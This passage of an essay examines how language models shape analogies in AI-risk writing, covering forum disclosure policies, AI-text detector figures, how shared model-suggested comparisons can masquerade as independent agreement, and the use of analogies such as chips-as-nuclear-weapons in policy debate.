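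Springer Nature, whose journals include *Nature* and *Philosophical Studies*, adopted a policy in 2023 that a model can't be an author and that authors must document its use. They don't have to document copy-editing for readability, style and tone, and a change from "could" to "will" might easily pass as a style edit.

SocArXiv, an online archive of social science papers, says in *AI policy* that its moderators receive many poor and sometimes fraudulent machine-written papers. But real researchers also use models to translate and copy-edit, and those tools may alter the text without anyone checking. The archive relies on its moderators' judgement and has declined to enter a technological arms race.

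### How much of the writing comes from models

Nobody appears to have published the share of AI-written posts on any of these three forums. In *Wholly AI-generated posts should not be allowed on the EA Forum*, a daily reader complains that long, complicated posts from brand-new users are mostly machine-written, but that is one person's impression.

beSpacific's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (2026) relays an analysis by the news site Semafor of 310 guest columns in three leading American newspapers. Pangram rated 10 of them as at least 80% AI-written and another 40 as partly AI-written. According to The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop*, Pangram classed 41% of long posts on LinkedIn as AI-generated, and about 10% on Substack, where many people write about AI risk.

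Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* used an open version of the same detector on English-language web pages. FlowingData reports that about one in three of the pages published after ChatGPT's release showed signs of AI authorship.

All these figures depend on one company's technology, and they measure only wording. A writer who got the comparison from a model but wrote it in their own words would count as human in all of them.

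### A post that Claude helped with

AgentMa (2026) posted *But AI is Different* on the EA Forum on 31 May 2026, while the forum still required disclosure. The post attacks how worried people respond to comparisons, and describes three sceptical arguments from precedent. The first is that people have controlled coerced populations for millennia, so they can control AI systems. The second is that humans and chimpanzees don't single-mindedly pursue one goal, so nobody should expect an AI system to. The third is that current systems show no sign of improving themselves, a claim that has dated quickly now that models do a growing share of the research at leading labs.

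AgentMa says that worried people answer each argument by saying a superintelligent system would be different. Since no such system exists, they can claim it would differ in whatever way suits their reply, and no observation can count against their worry.

The complaint is fair when the reply is only that enough intelligence will find a way. It is less fair in the first case, because coercion worked where the people in control had more power than the people they controlled, and that inference depends on the difference in power. An AI agent called Luci, commenting on the Substack copy of *But AI is Different*, pointed out that being unsure whether AI is an exception to past cases also means being unsure whether it is comparable to them.

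AgentMa begins the forum version with "Claude helped with this post. Thoughts are mine". Readers can't tell from this whether Claude suggested any of the precedents, drafted the replies attributed to worried people, or tidied finished paragraphs.

Each kind of help would call for a different check. If a model suggested the precedents, it would be useful to know which others it offered. If it drafted the replies, a reader should compare them with what worried people write. If it only polished the text, a reader should look for missing qualifications. A statement that "Thoughts are mine" doesn't rule out the model's influence, since people who write with a model can adopt its suggestions and still feel in full control.

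The Substack copy omits even the short disclosure about Claude, and its introduction says that a friend wrote the piece.

Other writers have been more specific. Fairless (2026) reports drafting and editing *Reasoning transparency demands AI-use disclosure* and using Claude and Grammarly for a light copy-edit. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), a LessWrong post about self-sabotage, begins by disclosing that AI helped substantially with the mathematics, so readers know which part to check. An equally useful disclosure for the paragraph about evolution would be, "I took the comparison from a book, and Claude added the idea that a mismatch could stay hidden."

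### Twenty essays and five sources

Knowing where a comparison came from is more important when many writers use similar models. People reasonably take it as a good sign when several writers reach the same idea separately. But models asked for analogies tend to return the same few, so writers who have never read one another can end up with the same comparison. Suppose a reader finds 20 essays that argue from evolution, with these invented origins:

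| Where the writer got the comparison | Essays | Independent sources |
|---|---|---|
| A language model | 11 | 1 |
| The same popular book | 6 | 1 |
| Their own study of the subject | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 20 | 5 |

If the model learned the comparison from the book, there are only four sources.

Suppose also that the reader starts out 10% confident in the conclusion, and that each independent discovery of the comparison multiplies the odds by 1.5. Five discoveries raise the reader's confidence to 46%. If the reader mistakes the 20 essays for 20 discoveries, it rises to 99.7%.

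People borrowed comparisons long before language models existed. Cotra took the chimpanzee comparison from a podcast, but she could name the podcast, so anyone who heard her interview knew not to count the two as independent discoveries. A model can offer a comparison without naming a source. Forums could ask writers where they got their comparisons, and "from Claude" would be enough for readers to count all essays with that answer as one discovery.

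Essays that share a comparison can still add their own evidence. If three of the eleven writers who got the comparison from a model also report different experiments on trained systems, each experiment counts as separate evidence.

### Comparisons in policy

A reader who mistakes repetition for agreement could do more harm when writing a law. In *AI is Like…* (2023), a review for the Legal Priorities Project, Matthijs Maas identifies 55 ways of framing AI, including as a brain, a tool and a weapon. Maas warns that careless analogies can lead to ineffective or even dangerous laws, especially once a bad analogy has become established.

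Comparisons carry more weight in law than elsewhere because courts try to treat like cases alike. An American court may hold a chatbot's maker liable for defects if it treats the chatbot as a product, but the Constitution may protect the chatbot's output if the court treats it as speech.

In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He was arguing that one rival should deny the other a technology, whereas Hinton had cited nuclear weapons to argue that rivals should cooperate. The history of nuclear weapons includes both treaties and export bans, so it can't show which policy is better for AI.

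Unlike a nuclear weapon, which is dangerous on arrival and has no everyday use, a chip needs electricity, software and skilled staff to do anything, and it can run a hospital's records as well as a weapons programme. But the case for restricting sales may still hold despite these differences. Without the analogy, the case is roughly that Chinese developers are short of advanced chips, so selling them more would speed up systems that China's military could use. Officials can investigate how severe the shortage is and how much faster the developers would go with more chips. Opponents can reply without an analogy too, for instance by arguing that sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers.

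A rule about AI-written text would do nothing here, since people are quite capable of producing a striking comparison without a model.

### What each requirement would catch

| Requirement | What it would catch | What it would miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model-written text | Paragraphs that a model wrote or rewrote | Comparisons that a model suggested and the writer reworded | Posts from people short of time or writing in a second language |
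| A label on the whole post | Posts that are mostly machine-written | One model-written paragraph in a long post | Readers may skip good arguments |
| A label on each passage | The polished paragraph itself | Suggested comparisons | Writers must keep track of who wrote what |
| Published notes and prompts | Dropped doubts, added claims, rejected comparisons | Whatever the writer leaves out of the record | Extra work, and few readers will look |
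| A literal statement of the claim | Conclusions that go beyond the comparison, whoever wrote them | False claims, plainly stated | A few minutes, and some loss of drama |

The best argument for a ban is that it would protect readers' time. A post used to take much longer to write than to read, so posting it was some evidence that the writer thought it worth the effort. Readers can't infer that from a machine-written post. Against this, a commenter in the EA Forum debate who works over 60 hours a week wrote that hostility to AI text had put them off posting. The head of the team that runs the forum gave the example of a good post on welfare technology, whose two authors had spoken their detailed thoughts to a model and let it write them up.

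In *midtermist12's quick takes*, another user complained that readers demand far more rigour from posts they suspect were written with AI help than from similar posts without it. Extra scrutiny seems reasonable for an analogy that a model may have polished, but it is unfair that an equally weak one written by a person gets less.

People who debate labels also argue by analogy. In the comments on *EA Forum LLM-use policy*, one person compared labels to the ingredients list on a food packet. Another replied that shoppers can't see what is in their food, while readers can see every word of a post and judge it directly. The reply is right when readers can check an analogy's mapping themselves. But they can't see a disanalogy that the model deleted or the nineteen comparisons that the writer rejected, so in those respects a post is more like the food packet.

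Labels that depend on the writer's own judgement have another weakness, which is that writers may misjudge their own text. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who dictates drafts and has Gemini turn them into prose, asked LessWrong's moderators whether authors could declare that they vouch for a post as fully as for their own unaided writing. A moderator answered that people are surprisingly bad at telling whether this is true. Another user in the same discussion had prepared two-thirds of a long series by dictating to Claude and had noticed no problems. In an update, which appears in the later copy of *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, that user called the results "basically useless" and was rewriting them by hand, though they mostly blamed their own dictation. Warnings also failed to make writers more careful in experiments, so a promise to stand by the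 text is weak protection.

Publishing the notes would help more, because readers could compare them with the final version, although a writer could still publish one tidy conversation and leave out the earlier ones. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) does part of this by publishing the prompt he uses for proofreading. He writes all his opinions himself and removes reasons that a model made up, such as a claim that some code "is designed to" be easy to maintain. The mechanism added to the paragraph about evolution is a similar case, since the writer never gave that explanation.

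A strict rule could hurt people writing in a second language the most. LessWrong advises them to write in their own language and ask a model for a word-for-word translation, which should preserve doubts better than a free rewrite. The EA Forum recommends asking a model to point out grammatical errors and then correcting them yourself. It also accepts a full redraft by a model with a note, although the automatic label may now group that post with those that involved no human thought. A detector can't distinguish between a careful argument that a model translated and an empty one that a model invented.

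These writers can write and check a short, literal statement in a second language more easily than a vivid paragraph. They can draft it in their own language, then check that "might" is still there in English. The request for a literal statement also applies equally to people who never use a model. A magazine editor could ask for one whenever an article's conclusion depends on a comparison, along with a note of where the comparison came from. A forum with 15 or 20 new posts a day would struggle to enforce this, but its readers can ask for both in the comments.

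### The case for vivid comparisons

Some advocates would object that literal statements only work for people who already follow the subject. The public has little time for it, and a listener may remember a comparison to a tiger cub long after forgetting a sentence about training objectives. If careful people stop using comparisons, only careless comparisons will remain, such as the argument that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world.

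A good analogy can also convey what a situation feels like, which a definition can't. In a 2023 column, Ezra Klein compared the arrival of powerful AI to the first weeks of Covid, when lockdowns were clearly coming but anyone who told their family to stock up on toilet paper sounded mad. Readers who lived through those weeks remember how it feels when events move faster than people react. The comparison isn't evidence that AI will move as fast as a virus, but Klein could argue for that separately.

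A weak comparison can make a good argument easier to dismiss. Someone who hears that a chip is like a nuclear bomb can answer that it isn't, and may then think they have refuted the whole case for export controls. That would make them harder to persuade when another advocate offers a better argument. This worry is plausible but not well established. Still, metaphors make arguments only slightly more persuasive on average, so an advocate who relies on a poor one risks undermining a good argument for little gain.

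Advocates can keep an analogy if they state the claim first, for example, "AI abilities may grow faster than governments can respond, as infections did in early 2020." A listener who objects that AI isn't a virus still has to say why governments would keep up. Using several different comparisons also makes it clearer that the argument doesn't depend on any one of them.
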